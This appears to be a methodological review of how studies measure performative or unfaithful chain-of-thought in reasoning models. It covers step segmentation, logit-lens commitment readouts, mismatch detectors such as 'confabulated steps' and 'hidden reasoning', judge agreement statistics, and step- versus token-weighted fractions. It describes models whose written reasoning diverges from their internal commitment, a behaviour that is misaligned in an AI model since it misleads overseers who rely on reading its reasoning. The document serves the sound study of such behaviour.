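Li and colleagues do count steps, using a rule-based parser that cuts a trace at line breaks, ends of sentences, numbering, and transition words such as "therefore" and "so". At the end of each step, they use the logit lens to estimate the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and treat the model as committed if that probability is above 0.3. A program separately checks whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their agreement measure is the share of steps at which these two yes-or-no results match.

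Agreement averages 61.9% across nine models and seven benchmarks, but it varies widely by benchmark. Averaged over the models, it is 27% on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, and 78% on GPQA-Diamond.

They also measure a timing gap, the number of steps between the model's apparent commitment and the first appearance of the answer in the text. If the readout crosses the threshold at step *c* of *T* and stays there, and the answer appears at a later step *s*, then:

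timing gap = *s* − *c*

agreement = 1 − (*s* − *c*)/*T*

In a trace of ten steps where *c* is 2 and *s* is 6, the gap is four steps and agreement is 60%. If a finer rule cuts every step in two, the gap grows to about eight steps, but agreement stays at about 60% because *T* also doubles. Agreement is therefore much less sensitive to step size than the gap is, provided the finer rule cuts all parts of the trace equally.

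Subtracting agreement from 100% doesn't give the performative fraction. In the pen example, the model settles on 8 dollars in sentence 4 and also writes "8" there. Sentences 5 and 6 are performative, but the readout and the text match at every sentence, so agreement is 100%. A long series of checks after the answer has appeared also raises agreement. Agreement rises too when the model commits to a wrong answer and the correct one never appears in the text, because both results are then "no" throughout.

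### Five kinds of mismatch and their denominators

Li and colleagues sort the mismatches with five detectors:

| Type | What sets off the detector | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | The readout and text disagree, and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 from the previous step | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability shifts sharply between neighbouring steps, with no matching change in the text | 19.9% |
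| Contradictory states | The readout and text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without any explicit correction | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The readout reaches the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

These are shares of 168,302 detections, not of steps. Li and colleagues separately analyzed 314 traces that contain confabulated steps. The traces had 1,704 confabulated steps, which made up 30.9% of the steps in a trace on average. The average across all traces would be lower because this analysis excludes traces without confabulated steps.

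Even the 58.0% may include steps that aren't cases of a model continuing to write after it has decided. The detector's written criterion requires disagreement and a stable probability, but the probability doesn't have to be high, so a step could qualify because the answer is already in the text while the readout stays near zero. In the 314 traces, the readout stayed committed throughout the confabulated steps, so this problem doesn't affect the 30.9%.

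It could affect the larger count. Li and colleagues estimate that about 85% of confabulated detections come from traces without premature convergence, and conclude that confabulation is more than a by-product of early commitment. But if a model commits and then writes several steps before stating its answer, the premature-convergence detector should also flag the trace. Many of the 85% may come from traces where the answer appeared in the text before the model committed, or never appeared in a form the program recognised.

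One model, Gemma 3 27B, compresses its output probabilities so much that three of the other detectors never trigger. All 5,880 of its mismatches count as confabulated. Leaving this model out lowers the overall confabulated share only slightly, to 56.5%.

### When is "two steps early" early?

The same gap contains more steps when each step is shorter. Chen and colleagues got 1.63 times as many steps when they split by sentence instead of by paragraph, so a gap of 10 of their paragraphs would be about 16 sentences. A rule that requires a gap of at least two steps therefore requires a delay of about 30 tokens with 15-token sentences, but about 200 tokens with 100-token paragraphs.

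In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has committed to its answer by step 2 and states it at step 6. This four-step gap counts as premature convergence. If a coarser rule joined the steps in groups of four, the commitment would fall in the first group and the answer in the second. The gap would then be one step, and the detector wouldn't flag it.

Published gaps are hard to interpret without the number of steps in the traces. Li and colleagues report an average gap of 24.1 steps for Qwen 3.5 9B on a task about tracking shuffled objects, but their benchmark description lists only three to seven steps for it. A gap can't be longer than its trace, so the description probably gives the number of steps a solution requires, not the number the parser finds.

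*Reasoning Theater* also includes an analysis that depends on step counts. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20% in the probe's confidence between neighbouring paragraphs, and checked whether the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation within 10 steps. The results were mixed, and changed substantially when they varied the threshold or the window. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the link between confidence shifts and these behaviours was strongest with windows of two to ten steps, while for GPT-OSS it appeared mainly with a window of one. They conclude that this method doesn't capture a consistent relationship. Differences in paragraph length may partly explain this, since 10 paragraphs can contain very different amounts of text.

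They also call a trace "high confidence" if the probe reads 90% or above at every step. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, 215 qualify. Adding readings between the existing ones could remove traces from this group but never add any, because each new reading could fall below 90%.

### Thresholds on change

A threshold on the level of confidence, such as Li and colleagues' 0.3, is fairly robust to step size. If confidence rises through 0.3 and stays above it, larger steps delay the recorded crossing by less than one step. A threshold on the change within a step is much more sensitive to step size, because confidence can change more over a longer step.

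Suppose a model's confidence in its answer rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 over a trace. With six paragraphs, each adds 0.1. With sixty sentences, each adds 0.01. A researcher who labels a step "unchanged" when confidence moves by less than 0.05 would give that label to none of the paragraphs and all of the sentences. But if the whole rise happens in one sentence, the choice of unit matters far less:

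| How confidence rises | Unchanged paragraphs | Unchanged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the trace | 0 of 6 (0%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| In a single sentence | 5 of 6 (83%) | 59 of 60 (98%) |

If confidence rises evenly by *R* over *n* steps, each step changes it by *R*/*n*, so every step counts as unchanged once *n* is greater than *R* divided by the threshold. In this example, that takes more than 12 steps with a threshold of 0.05, and more than 30 with Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.02. Smaller steps can also split one large shift into several small ones. Text that counted as hidden reasoning could then count as confabulated, even though the text and the model's confidence at each point in it are the same.

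Real traces often look more like the second row. When Scalena and colleagues plotted gpt-oss-20b's confidence after each sentence on MATH-500, most readings were close to either the starting or the final level. Li and colleagues moved their commitment threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, and average agreement changed by less than 0.003, which suggests that the readout did not often spend many steps between those values.

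The probability also changed by less than 0.001 in 90.1% of the confabulated steps in Li and colleagues' 314 traces, far below the detector's threshold. If ten such steps in a row were joined into one, the total change would still be below 0.01, half the threshold. Most of the confabulated steps would therefore probably keep their label if the unit were a paragraph. The effect on the remaining steps is less clear, as is the effect on traces where the model's preferred answer changes several times.

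Step size can also matter when there is no fixed threshold. Scalena and colleagues place the commitment boundary at the sentence with the largest gain in confidence. Suppose three sentences in the first paragraph each add 0.15, and one sentence in the fourth paragraph adds 0.3. The boundary is then in the fourth paragraph, but measuring gains by paragraph would move it to the first, which gains 0.45 in total. Such a shift is unlikely in a typical gpt-oss-20b trace on MATH-500, where the largest gain is several times the second largest, but it could happen in traces with less abrupt changes.

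### What the parser check tests

Replacing the parser's boundaries with human ones barely changed Li and colleagues' results, but the two sets of steps were about the same length. The boundary F1 of 0.87 leaves little room for a difference in length. If the human annotators had marked three-sentence paragraphs while the parser cut at every sentence, the parser would have found every human boundary. Only a third of its own boundaries would have matched one, so F1 would have been 0.5. In general, if one set of steps is *r* times as long as the other and every boundary of the longer steps is also a boundary of the shorter ones, F1 is 2/(*r* + 1). A score of 0.87 then corresponds to steps only 30% longer.

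Li and colleagues' test of their detector thresholds doesn't show the effect of a larger change in step size either. If confidence rises evenly, halving the step size has the same effect as doubling the threshold for a change in confidence, so varying the threshold could stand in for varying the step. They raised and lowered their thresholds by up to 50% and reported how much the mix of mismatch types differed between two groups of models (at most 3.5 percentage points). But they didn't report how far the mix moved within each group, so both groups could have shifted together.

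Zhai and colleagues come closer to testing step size. They join any piece shorter than 12 words to the previous one, and they also tried limits of 6, 18 and 24 words. Across all four limits, redundancy in DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 traces stayed between 75.7% and 76.3%. A relative measure should be this stable, since joining steps lowers both the number needed and the total. However, the test only affects short pieces. Its results are also higher than the paper's main figure of 69.0% for the same model and benchmark, so some other part of the analysis must differ.

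In the same study, changing the model that gives the forced answer had a much larger effect. When Qwen3-30B-Thinking answered from its own unfinished MATH-500 traces, 91% of the steps were redundant, compared with 31% when GPT-4o-mini answered from the same traces, cut into the same steps.

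## How does the unit affect agreement between judges?

Two judges who read the same trace can disagree about where its steps begin and end, and about how to label each step. Most studies measure only agreement on labels, because they give every judge the same steps. Step size can affect both kinds of agreement, but longer steps don't reliably raise or lower either.

### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of steps to which two judges give the same label. This can be high by luck. If both judges call nearly every step performative, they will agree on most steps even if they choose the exceptions at random. Several coefficients correct for this with the same formula:

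coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would give. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement:

- Cohen's kappa compares two judges. For each label, it multiplies the share of steps to which one judge gives that label by the other judge's share, then adds up the products.
- Fleiss' kappa works for more than two judges. It pools their labels, squares each label's share and adds up the squares.
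- Gwet's AC1 also pools the labels. With *m* labels whose shares are *q*, chance agreement is the sum of *q*(1 − *q*) over all labels, divided by *m* − 1. This is small when one label dominates.

In an invented example, two judges label 100 steps as performative or faithful. They disagree on 10 steps, and each judge calls 5 of those performative.

| Both say performative | Both say faithful | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
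|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 88 | 2 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 |

In the second row, each judge calls 93 steps performative. Under kappa, chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, so the observed 90% is barely an improvement. Under AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or 13%. Both coefficients are informative, because the judges agree on most steps but on only two of the 12 that at least one of them calls faithful.

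Step size matters here because merging steps changes how common each label is. Suppose the judges label sentences as in the first row, and a researcher joins every three sentences into a paragraph. The researcher then derives each judge's paragraph labels with the "any" or "majority" rule. If the sentences are independent of each other, the results are:

| Steps | Performative | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
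|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Paragraphs, "any" | 87.5% | 93% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Paragraphs, "majority" | 50% | 86% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Under the "any" rule, merging sentences into paragraphs raises percentage agreement and AC1 but lowers kappa. Under the "majority" rule, it lowers all three. The judges' opinions of the sentences don't change, so a study that reported only one coefficient could make paragraphs look easier or harder to judge.

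### Agreement on boundaries

Boundary F1 compares the places where two judges cut a trace:

F1 = 2 × shared boundaries / (one judge's boundaries + the other's)

Strict F1 counts a boundary that is one word off as a complete miss. F1 also doesn't correct for chance. If two judges independently cut at a random share *p* of the possible places, their expected F1 is about *p*. They would score about 0.8 by chance if they cut at 80% of sentence ends, but only about 0.2 if they cut at 20%. The same F1 is therefore better evidence of agreement when steps are several sentences long. The 0.87 that Li and colleagues report for their parser would be less impressive if nearly every sentence end were a boundary.

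Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement on boundaries and labels together. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes a family of alpha coefficients for "unitizing", in which annotators first divide the material into units and then label them. These coefficients are harder to compute and interpret than the ordinary alpha.

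*Why are many businesses instilling a DevOps culture into their organization?* (2020) explains two unitized alpha coefficients that weight each passage by its length. One measures how well judges agree on which text is relevant, and the other how well they agree on its code. This approach also suits written reasoning. *Challenges in the Automatic Analysis of Students' Diagnostic Reasoning* (2018) used a unitized alpha for texts by students of teaching and medicine, in which annotators could mark segments of any length, even overlapping ones.

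Two judges can have perfect length-weighted agreement on labels and still get different performative fractions when they count steps. Suppose they agree that the first 60 tokens of a trace are faithful and the last 40 are performative. Both divide the faithful part into the same three steps, but the first judge treats the performative part as one step and the second divides it into four. Length-weighted alpha for labels is perfect because they agree on the label of every token, but the first judge's performative fraction is 1/4 (25%) and the second's is 4/7 (57%). Boundary F1 is only 0.67 because the second judge marks three extra boundaries.

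### Labels on steps cut in advance

When all annotators receive the same steps, their agreement on labels doesn't measure whether they would agree on step boundaries. In *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators sorted the steps of 31 traces by function, such as planning or restating. Their agreement was very high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89), but one of the researchers had already divided the traces into the steps that all the annotators used.

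Dividing these traces into steps required judgment. Lee and colleagues usually treat a sentence as one step, but they split it when its clauses have different functions, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." An annotator who kept this sentence whole would have to label either the calculation or the plan, and another annotator might choose differently. The alpha shows that people can label these steps consistently, but it doesn't measure whether they would have divided the traces into the same steps.

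*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) also used steps fixed before labelling. Its annotators decided whether the documents given to the model supported each step, not whether the step reflected how the model reached its answer. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for this decision and 0.75 for the type of error. This agreement is impressive because the researchers chose traces on which three language-model judges had disagreed.

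Agreement can be much lower with steps of a similar kind. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.49 for whether the evidence supported a step and 0.46 for whether the step was logically correct. Rare labels may partly explain the low alpha for logical correctness, since only 18.5% of the traces in the evaluation set contained a logical error. They are less likely to explain the low alpha for evidence support, because 77.3% of traces had a step that the evidence did not fully support. The tasks and annotators also differed between the two studies, so the difference in agreement can't be attributed to the steps.

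In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled complete traces as faithful or unfaithful, and kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. These figures describe agreement after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. In *GRACE*, the annotators labelled every step independently, so comparing agreement between the two would unfairly favour whole traces.

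Measured agreement also depends on whether a study counts it by step or by trace. Across the full *GRACE* collection, the three model judges were unanimous on 79.2% of steps. The traces had about four steps each, so if disagreements were independent across steps, the judges would be unanimous on every step in 39% of traces. Cutting the same text into more steps would create more chances to disagree.

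### Judging a step and finding it

A judge may also have to find the step that a verdict refers to. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model judge a checklist for each mathematics problem. The judge decided whether the solution satisfied each item and named the step most closely associated with it. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 89.3% of 664 items, with a kappa of 0.76. When the judge and the annotators both named a particular step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

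Judges choose between only two verdicts but usually among more than two steps, so the percentages aren't directly comparable and may make finding the step look harder than it is. Solutions in a separate sample from the same study averaged about five steps. Two judges choosing among five steps at random would agree 20% of the time, and correcting the 80.7% agreement on steps for this gives 0.76, the same as the kappa for verdicts. If judges tend to name certain steps, chance agreement is higher and the corrected score is lower, but the difference in difficulty may still be small.

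When Xie and colleagues ran the judge repeatedly on the same solutions, it named the same step 99.7% of the time, so its disagreements with the annotators about steps were not random noise. The judge and the annotators seem to apply different criteria when assigning some items to steps. Numbered headings in each solution fixed the step boundaries in advance, and neither this study nor *GRACE* varied step size.

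Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, provide clearer evidence that locating an error is harder than noticing one. They took 450 correct mathematical solutions, with a median of 13 steps, and replaced one step in each with a plausible step that didn't follow from the previous ones. Judges either assessed the replaced step after seeing the steps before it, or read the whole solution and named the faulty step. *C²-Faith* also measured false alarms on the original solutions.

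| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: errors caught | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

When given whole solutions, the judges usually reported an error but often chose the wrong step. The best judge, o4-mini, identified the correct step 68.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 55.8% of the time. So judges may agree that a trace contains an unfaithful step but disagree about which one.

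False alarm rates are higher for whole solutions than for single steps, but a whole solution gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 10% of steps at random would flag about three quarters of 13-step solutions. The rates in the table are lower than that, so the judges probably raised fewer false alarms per step when they read the whole solution. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the most false alarms on single steps but not on whole solutions, so the best judge can also depend on the unit.

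### One label per case, or one per step

Li and colleagues used three language models as judges to label the main mismatch in each of 300 cases. Pairs of judges agreed on 77% to 82% of cases, and all three agreed on 71%. AC1 was 0.78, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.36. The two statistics differ so much because 82% of the labels were "premature convergence". With labels this unbalanced, the estimated chance agreement is about 68% under Fleiss' kappa but about 8% under AC1.

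Li and colleagues prefer AC1 because it is more stable when one label dominates. AC1 is a reasonable summary of how often the judges agree, but the low kappa indicates that most of this agreement is on one common label and that the judges agreed much less about which cases were exceptions.

The judges' majority label matched the automatic detectors' label in only 24% of cases. Li and colleagues used a stratified sample. If it contained equal numbers of the five types, judges who assigned labels at random would have matched the detectors about 20% of the time.

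The difference in units and the overlap between categories are simpler explanations for this than Li and colleagues' view that performative text convinces readers. Of 12,004 cases, 2,123 strongly triggered the detector for premature convergence, and all of these also triggered another detector. The severity scores for premature convergence and contradictory states correlated at 0.94. A judge who chooses one of these labels when the detectors indicate the other may be describing the same event.

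Units and overlap probably don't explain everything. Those 2,123 cases are only 18% of the pool, even counting whole cases as the judges did. The judged sample may have included a higher proportion of them, but the judges probably also used "premature convergence" more loosely than the detector, which requires a gap of at least two steps. Overlap can't explain most ordinary cases, since 73% of cases in the same pool triggered exactly one detector.

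It is also unclear what the judges saw. According to the main text, they received only the trace, but according to an appendix, they also received summary signals from the analysis. If the appendix is right, the result can't show what someone reading only the trace would miss. A better test would have the same judges label individual steps, with and without the readout.

Li and colleagues also had three people label 100 cases using the text and a summary of the readout, with an agreement (AC1) of 0.71. The annotators were most reliable at identifying confabulated steps and premature convergence. Most of their disagreements were about whether a case showed contradictory states or hidden reasoning. This suggests people can tell some of the categories apart when they have the readout. But they too gave one label per case, so the study doesn't show how well they would agree on single steps.

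### The judge's instructions

A judge's instructions can change a result far more than any change of unit tested so far. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a correct trace, discarded the text after it and had the model continue. They classified a continuation as error propagation if it ended in a wrong answer. Otherwise, a language-model judge decided whether the model had noticed and corrected the error or silently bypassed it.

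Jia and Mu had a judge label the same 15,336 continuations, all of which had reached the right answer, under four different prompts. The judge labelled 4.0% of them silent bypass when the prompt defined bypass strictly, and 89.2% when it defined correction strictly. The number of error propagations could not change, because Jia and Mu rejudged only the continuations that had reached the right answer.

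By comparison, when Chen and colleagues switched from paragraphs to sentences, which were slightly shorter, no category changed by more than 6.15 percentage points. A larger change of unit might have a larger effect, but two studies that use the same steps could still report very different fractions if their prompts differ by a few words.

High agreement between judges wouldn't reveal this problem if they all had the same instructions. Two people labelled 500 of Jia and Mu's continuations using written criteria, with a kappa of 0.93. But labels from the four prompts matched their final labels between 20.3% and 84.2% of the time, and the prompt used for the main results matched 63.0%. That prompt probably inflated the count of self-corrections because it allowed continuations that used the right value without ever mentioning the error.

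The sample deliberately included many continuations on which the prompts disagreed, so these percentages don't represent continuations in general. They do illustrate the point in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that agreement is necessary for good labels but doesn't guarantee them.

### Short steps lose context, long steps become mixed

Judges may be unsure of the purpose of a short step. A longer step is more likely to contain parts that fit different labels, and judges may disagree about which part should determine the label for the whole step. Agreement could therefore be highest at an intermediate step size, which could differ between labels.

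Judges can agree even when they lack context. If two judges see only one sentence from a check of a calculation, both may mistake it for part of the original calculation and give it the same wrong label. Showing judges the whole trace helps with this, but it doesn't settle how they should label a mixed paragraph.

No study appears to have measured agreement between judges on the same traces, with the same labels, at two step sizes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, come closest. Human annotators labelled DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 mathematics problems, which contained 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences. They sorted paragraphs into three categories (general work, exploration and verification) and sentences into seven. The researchers then measured how often language models chose the same labels. GPT-4.1's results were:

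| Instructions | Paragraphs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 44.4% | 59.5% |
| With labelled examples | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| With the annotators' guidebook | 74.0% | 67.6% |
| With both | 75.7% | 68.1% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with people more often on sentences than on paragraphs when given the basic prompt, but more often on paragraphs when given the guidebook. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same reversal.

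The guidebook may help more with paragraphs because it includes rules for mixed ones. For example, a paragraph that mainly advances the solution counts as general work, even if one of its sentences checks a result. A model can't easily infer this convention from the category's name. The human annotators labelled all the paragraphs in a solution before its sentences, which helped them recognise when a sentence announcing a plan was part of a longer check.

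The raw agreement rates aren't directly comparable because paragraphs and sentences have different numbers of labels. If the labels were equally common, random guessing would be right 33% of the time for paragraphs and 14% for sentences. After correcting for chance on that assumption, GPT-4.1 scores 0.17 on paragraphs and 0.53 on sentences with the basic prompt, and 0.61 and 0.62 with the guidebook. The correction is rough because the labels weren't equally common, but the results suggest that clear instructions removed most of the difference between the two units.

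## When do step-weighted and token-weighted fractions differ?

Once researchers have labelled every step in a trace, they can count each step once, or they can count the tokens inside it:

step-weighted fraction = performative steps ÷ all steps

token-weighted fraction = tokens in performative steps ÷ all tokens

Step-weighted and token-weighted fractions are equal if performative and faithful steps have the same average length. Otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose a trace has six performative remarks of 10 tokens each, such as "Wait, let me go over that once more", and four faithful calculations of 60 tokens each. Then 60% of the steps are performative, but they contain only 20% of the tokens (60 of 300). Both figures are correct. The first measures how often the model writes something performative, and the second measures how much of the text is performative.

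### Deriving the gap

Let *q* be the performative share of steps, *Lp* the mean length of performative steps, *Lf* the mean length of faithful steps and *L* the mean length of all steps. In a trace of *N* steps, the performative ones contain *N* × *q* × *Lp* tokens, out of *N* × *L* in total. So:

token-weighted fraction = *q* × *Lp* / *L*

Subtracting *q* gives the gap between the two fractions:

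gap = *q*(*Lp* − *L*) / *L*

The overall mean is *L* = *q* × *Lp* + (1 − *q*) × *Lf*, so *Lp* − *L* equals (1 − *q*)(*Lp* − *Lf*). Therefore:

token-weighted − step-weighted = *q*(1 − *q*)(*Lp* − *Lf*) / *L*

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.4 × (10 − 60) / 30 = −0.4, which is the drop from 60% to 20%.

Step lengths can vary enormously without creating a gap, as long as the two kinds of step have the same average. The gap also shrinks when nearly all the steps have the same label, because *q*(1 − *q*) is then close to zero. The table shows the token-weighted fraction for different values of *q*:

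| Average length of performative steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps | 90% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the faithful average | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| Half | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| The same | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Twice | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| Four times | 31% | 80% | 97% |

If the longer kind of step is on average *r* times as long as the shorter kind, the two fractions differ by at most (√*r* − 1)/(√*r* + 1). This maximum is about 10 percentage points when *r* is 1.5, 17 points when *r* is 2, and 33 points when *r* is 4. A reader who knows the two average lengths can therefore calculate the maximum without seeing the traces.

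Which fraction is higher can depend on the splitting rule. Sentence splitting turns remarks like "Hmm, let me check the sum" into very short steps. If many of these are performative, the performative fraction will be lower when weighted by tokens than when weighted by steps. Splitting at blank lines tends to make the token-weighted fraction higher when a model sets its equations apart but writes its performative checks as long paragraphs.

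### Re-cutting text that already has labels

A token-weighted fraction stays the same when a researcher moves step boundaries without changing any token's label. In the pen example, joining the two performative sentences into one step lowers the step-weighted fraction from 33% to 20%. The token-weighted fraction stays at 35%, because those sentences still contain 23 of the trace's 66 words and symbols.

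This protection ends when a step contains both faithful and performative text but must take one label. If the researcher also merges sentence 4, which settles the answer, with the recheck, the new step has 32 words and symbols. Labelling it faithful makes both performative fractions zero, while labelling it performative makes the step-weighted fraction 25% and the word-weighted fraction 48%. The word-weighted fraction is more sensitive to this label because the mixed step is the longest in the trace.

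The ten-step trace shows the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose each of its four calculations shares a paragraph with one of the short remarks, and the other two remarks stay separate. The token-weighted fraction then rises from 20% to 100% under the "any" rule and falls to 7% under the "all" rule.

Some token-weighted measures depend on the unit because a unit determines where the count starts. Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, measure the share of a response that comes after the model has stated the correct answer:

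external redundancy = 1 − (tokens up to and including the first sentence with the correct answer ÷ all tokens)

External redundancy is measured in tokens, but the count starts at the end of a sentence. If that sentence ends at token 400 of a 1,000-token response, external redundancy is 60%. If the count started at the end of the surrounding paragraph instead, at token 550, it would be 45%.

Rescoring the text in longer units can also change the result, however the scores are weighted. Zhen and colleagues measure repetition before the answer by sliding a window over the sentences and calculating how similar neighbouring windows are in meaning. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1's solutions looked more repetitive than human-written ones, but the difference shrank as the windows grew. They attribute this to longer windows averaging out local repetition. Weighting the windows by tokens wouldn't recover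 that local repetition.

### Pooling steps or averaging traces

Researchers with more than one trace must also choose whether to pool the steps from all the traces and calculate one fraction, or calculate a fraction for each trace and average the results. Pooling gives a 400-step trace ten times the weight of a 40-step trace, while averaging weights them equally.

This choice is separate from the choice between steps and tokens, so the same labels can produce four different fractions. Take the ten-step trace again, and add a second trace of 40 steps, each with 30 tokens, of which 36 are performative:

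| | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First trace | 6 of 10 (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Second trace | 36 of 40 (90%) | 1,080 of 1,200 (90%) |
| Average of the two traces | 75% | 55% |
| Pooled | 42 of 50 (84%) | 1,140 of 1,500 (76%) |

A paper could truthfully report that 55%, 75%, 76% or 84% of this model's reasoning is performative. The pooled fraction is higher than the per-trace average here because the longer trace is more performative. It would be lower if the longer trace were less performative, and equal if length and performativity were unrelated.

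Pooling traces suits questions about a whole body of text, such as how much of what a monitor reads is performative, while averaging per-trace fractions suits questions about a typical trace. A few very long traces can dominate a pooled fraction. Very short traces can distort an average, because a two-step trace can score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

The effect is noticeable in real data. Zhai and colleagues, who measured how much of the end of a trace a model can do without, average over traces. They also report the mean number of steps in a trace and the mean number needed for a correct forced answer, so a reader can work out the pooled version. On MATH-500, pooling lowers redundancy for all four models:

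| Model | Average over traces | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.0% | 64% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.0% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3% | 55% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.9% | 85% |

The difference goes in this direction because harder problems produce longer traces, and a larger share of those traces is necessary. For example, QwQ-32B's redundancy falls from 94.7% on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 84.7% on the hardest.

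On GSM8K, the easier set of math problems, pooling instead raises redundancy by 2 to 5 points for three of the models and barely changes it for DeepSeek-R1. Most of these traces need only their first step, so longer traces have higher redundancy.

Researchers also have to choose weights when they combine benchmarks. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino et al., 2026) tests PUMA, a method that stops a model once its reasoning seems to have settled. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PUMA saved 43.2% of tokens on OlympiadBench but only 4.0% on GPQA-Diamond. The overall saving is 35.6% because larger benchmarks count for more. With equal weights for all five benchmarks, it would be 29.2%. The overall accuracy in the same row does use equal weights, so the overall saving and accuracy are averages over different mixtures of problems.

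### How large is the gap in practice?

The best direct comparison of step and token weighting suggests the gap can be small. Zhai and colleagues calculated redundancy in both steps and words. Both measures use the same cut-off point in each trace, so any difference comes from weighting.

The two measures differed by at most 4.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and by no more than 1.5 points in five of them. The results for three of the models were:

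| Model | Benchmark | Redundant steps | Redundant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 61.1% |

Steps and words rank the eight combinations in the same order except for one pair, although Zhai and colleagues say the rankings are identical. DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 ranks above the distilled model on GSM8K by steps (69.0% to 67.5%) but slightly below it by words (68.9% to 69.2%).

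In these MATH-500 results, pooling instead of averaging changes the three models' figures by 5 to 7 points, while switching from steps to words changes them by less than half a point.

The largest gap, for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, implies that redundant steps were about three quarters as long as needed ones on average. This estimate is rough because the formula is exact only for a single trace or for pooled steps, and these figures are averages over traces. In the other rows, the average lengths of redundant and needed steps must have been within about 10% of each other.

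The study's 12-word minimum for a step probably explains some of this agreement, because a remark like "Wait, let me check" rarely counts as its own step. Such remarks cause the large gap in the invented trace at the start of this section. Zhai and colleagues don't report how much word-weighted and step-weighted fractions differ without a minimum.

Everything after the cut-off counts as redundant by definition, so the redundant part of a trace contains calculations, checks and summaries of many lengths. The needed part is often just the opening step. For most traces, whether the step-weighted and token-weighted fractions agree therefore depends mainly on whether the opening step is about as long as the average one.

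This makes the result a fairly good guide to other measures that label everything after some point as performative. It is a weaker guide to labels that a judge assigns step by step, because a judge may pick out one kind of text, such as short self-checks, which could easily differ in length from the rest. No published study appears to report both fractions for steps that judges labelled performative.

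Step lengths can be uneven. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split traces at every line break, single or double. Most of the resulting steps had few tokens, but a small number were very long. They counted steps because token counts depend more on wording, formatting and how each model divides text into tokens. They found the same general pattern when they counted tokens, with models writing far more than they needed to reach a correct answer.

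A long tail like this makes the token-weighted fraction depend heavily on a few labels, although it doesn't create a gap by itself. Suppose a trace has 99 steps of 20 tokens and one step of 1,000 tokens, and 49 of the short steps are performative. If the long step is also performative, the step-weighted fraction is 50% and the token-weighted fraction is 66%. If the long step is faithful, the fractions are 49% and 33%. A judge who mislabels the long step would therefore change the step-weighted fraction by one point and the token-weighted fraction by more than 33 points.

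Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent-Informed Reasoning*, report much larger differences between tokens and longer units, but for a different reason. They measured how much attention a model pays to each earlier token when it reaches the marker that ends its reasoning, and gave each segment of the trace the average score of its tokens. They then reported the share of tokens and the share of segments that had high scores.

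On MATH500, 59.9% of tokens but only 39.2% of segments had high scores for s1-32B, a model trained for efficient reasoning. For SpecReason, a method in which a smaller model writes part of the reasoning, the figures were 44.4% and 53.8%. So s1-32B looks less redundant than SpecReason by tokens but more redundant by segments.

This reversal can't be attributed to weighting alone, because Wang and colleagues score tokens and segments separately, with a different threshold for each. A true token-weighted version would count all the tokens inside high-scoring segments. Under their method, a segment with two very important tokens and 50 unimportant ones could fall below the segment threshold but still contribute to the share of high-scoring tokens.

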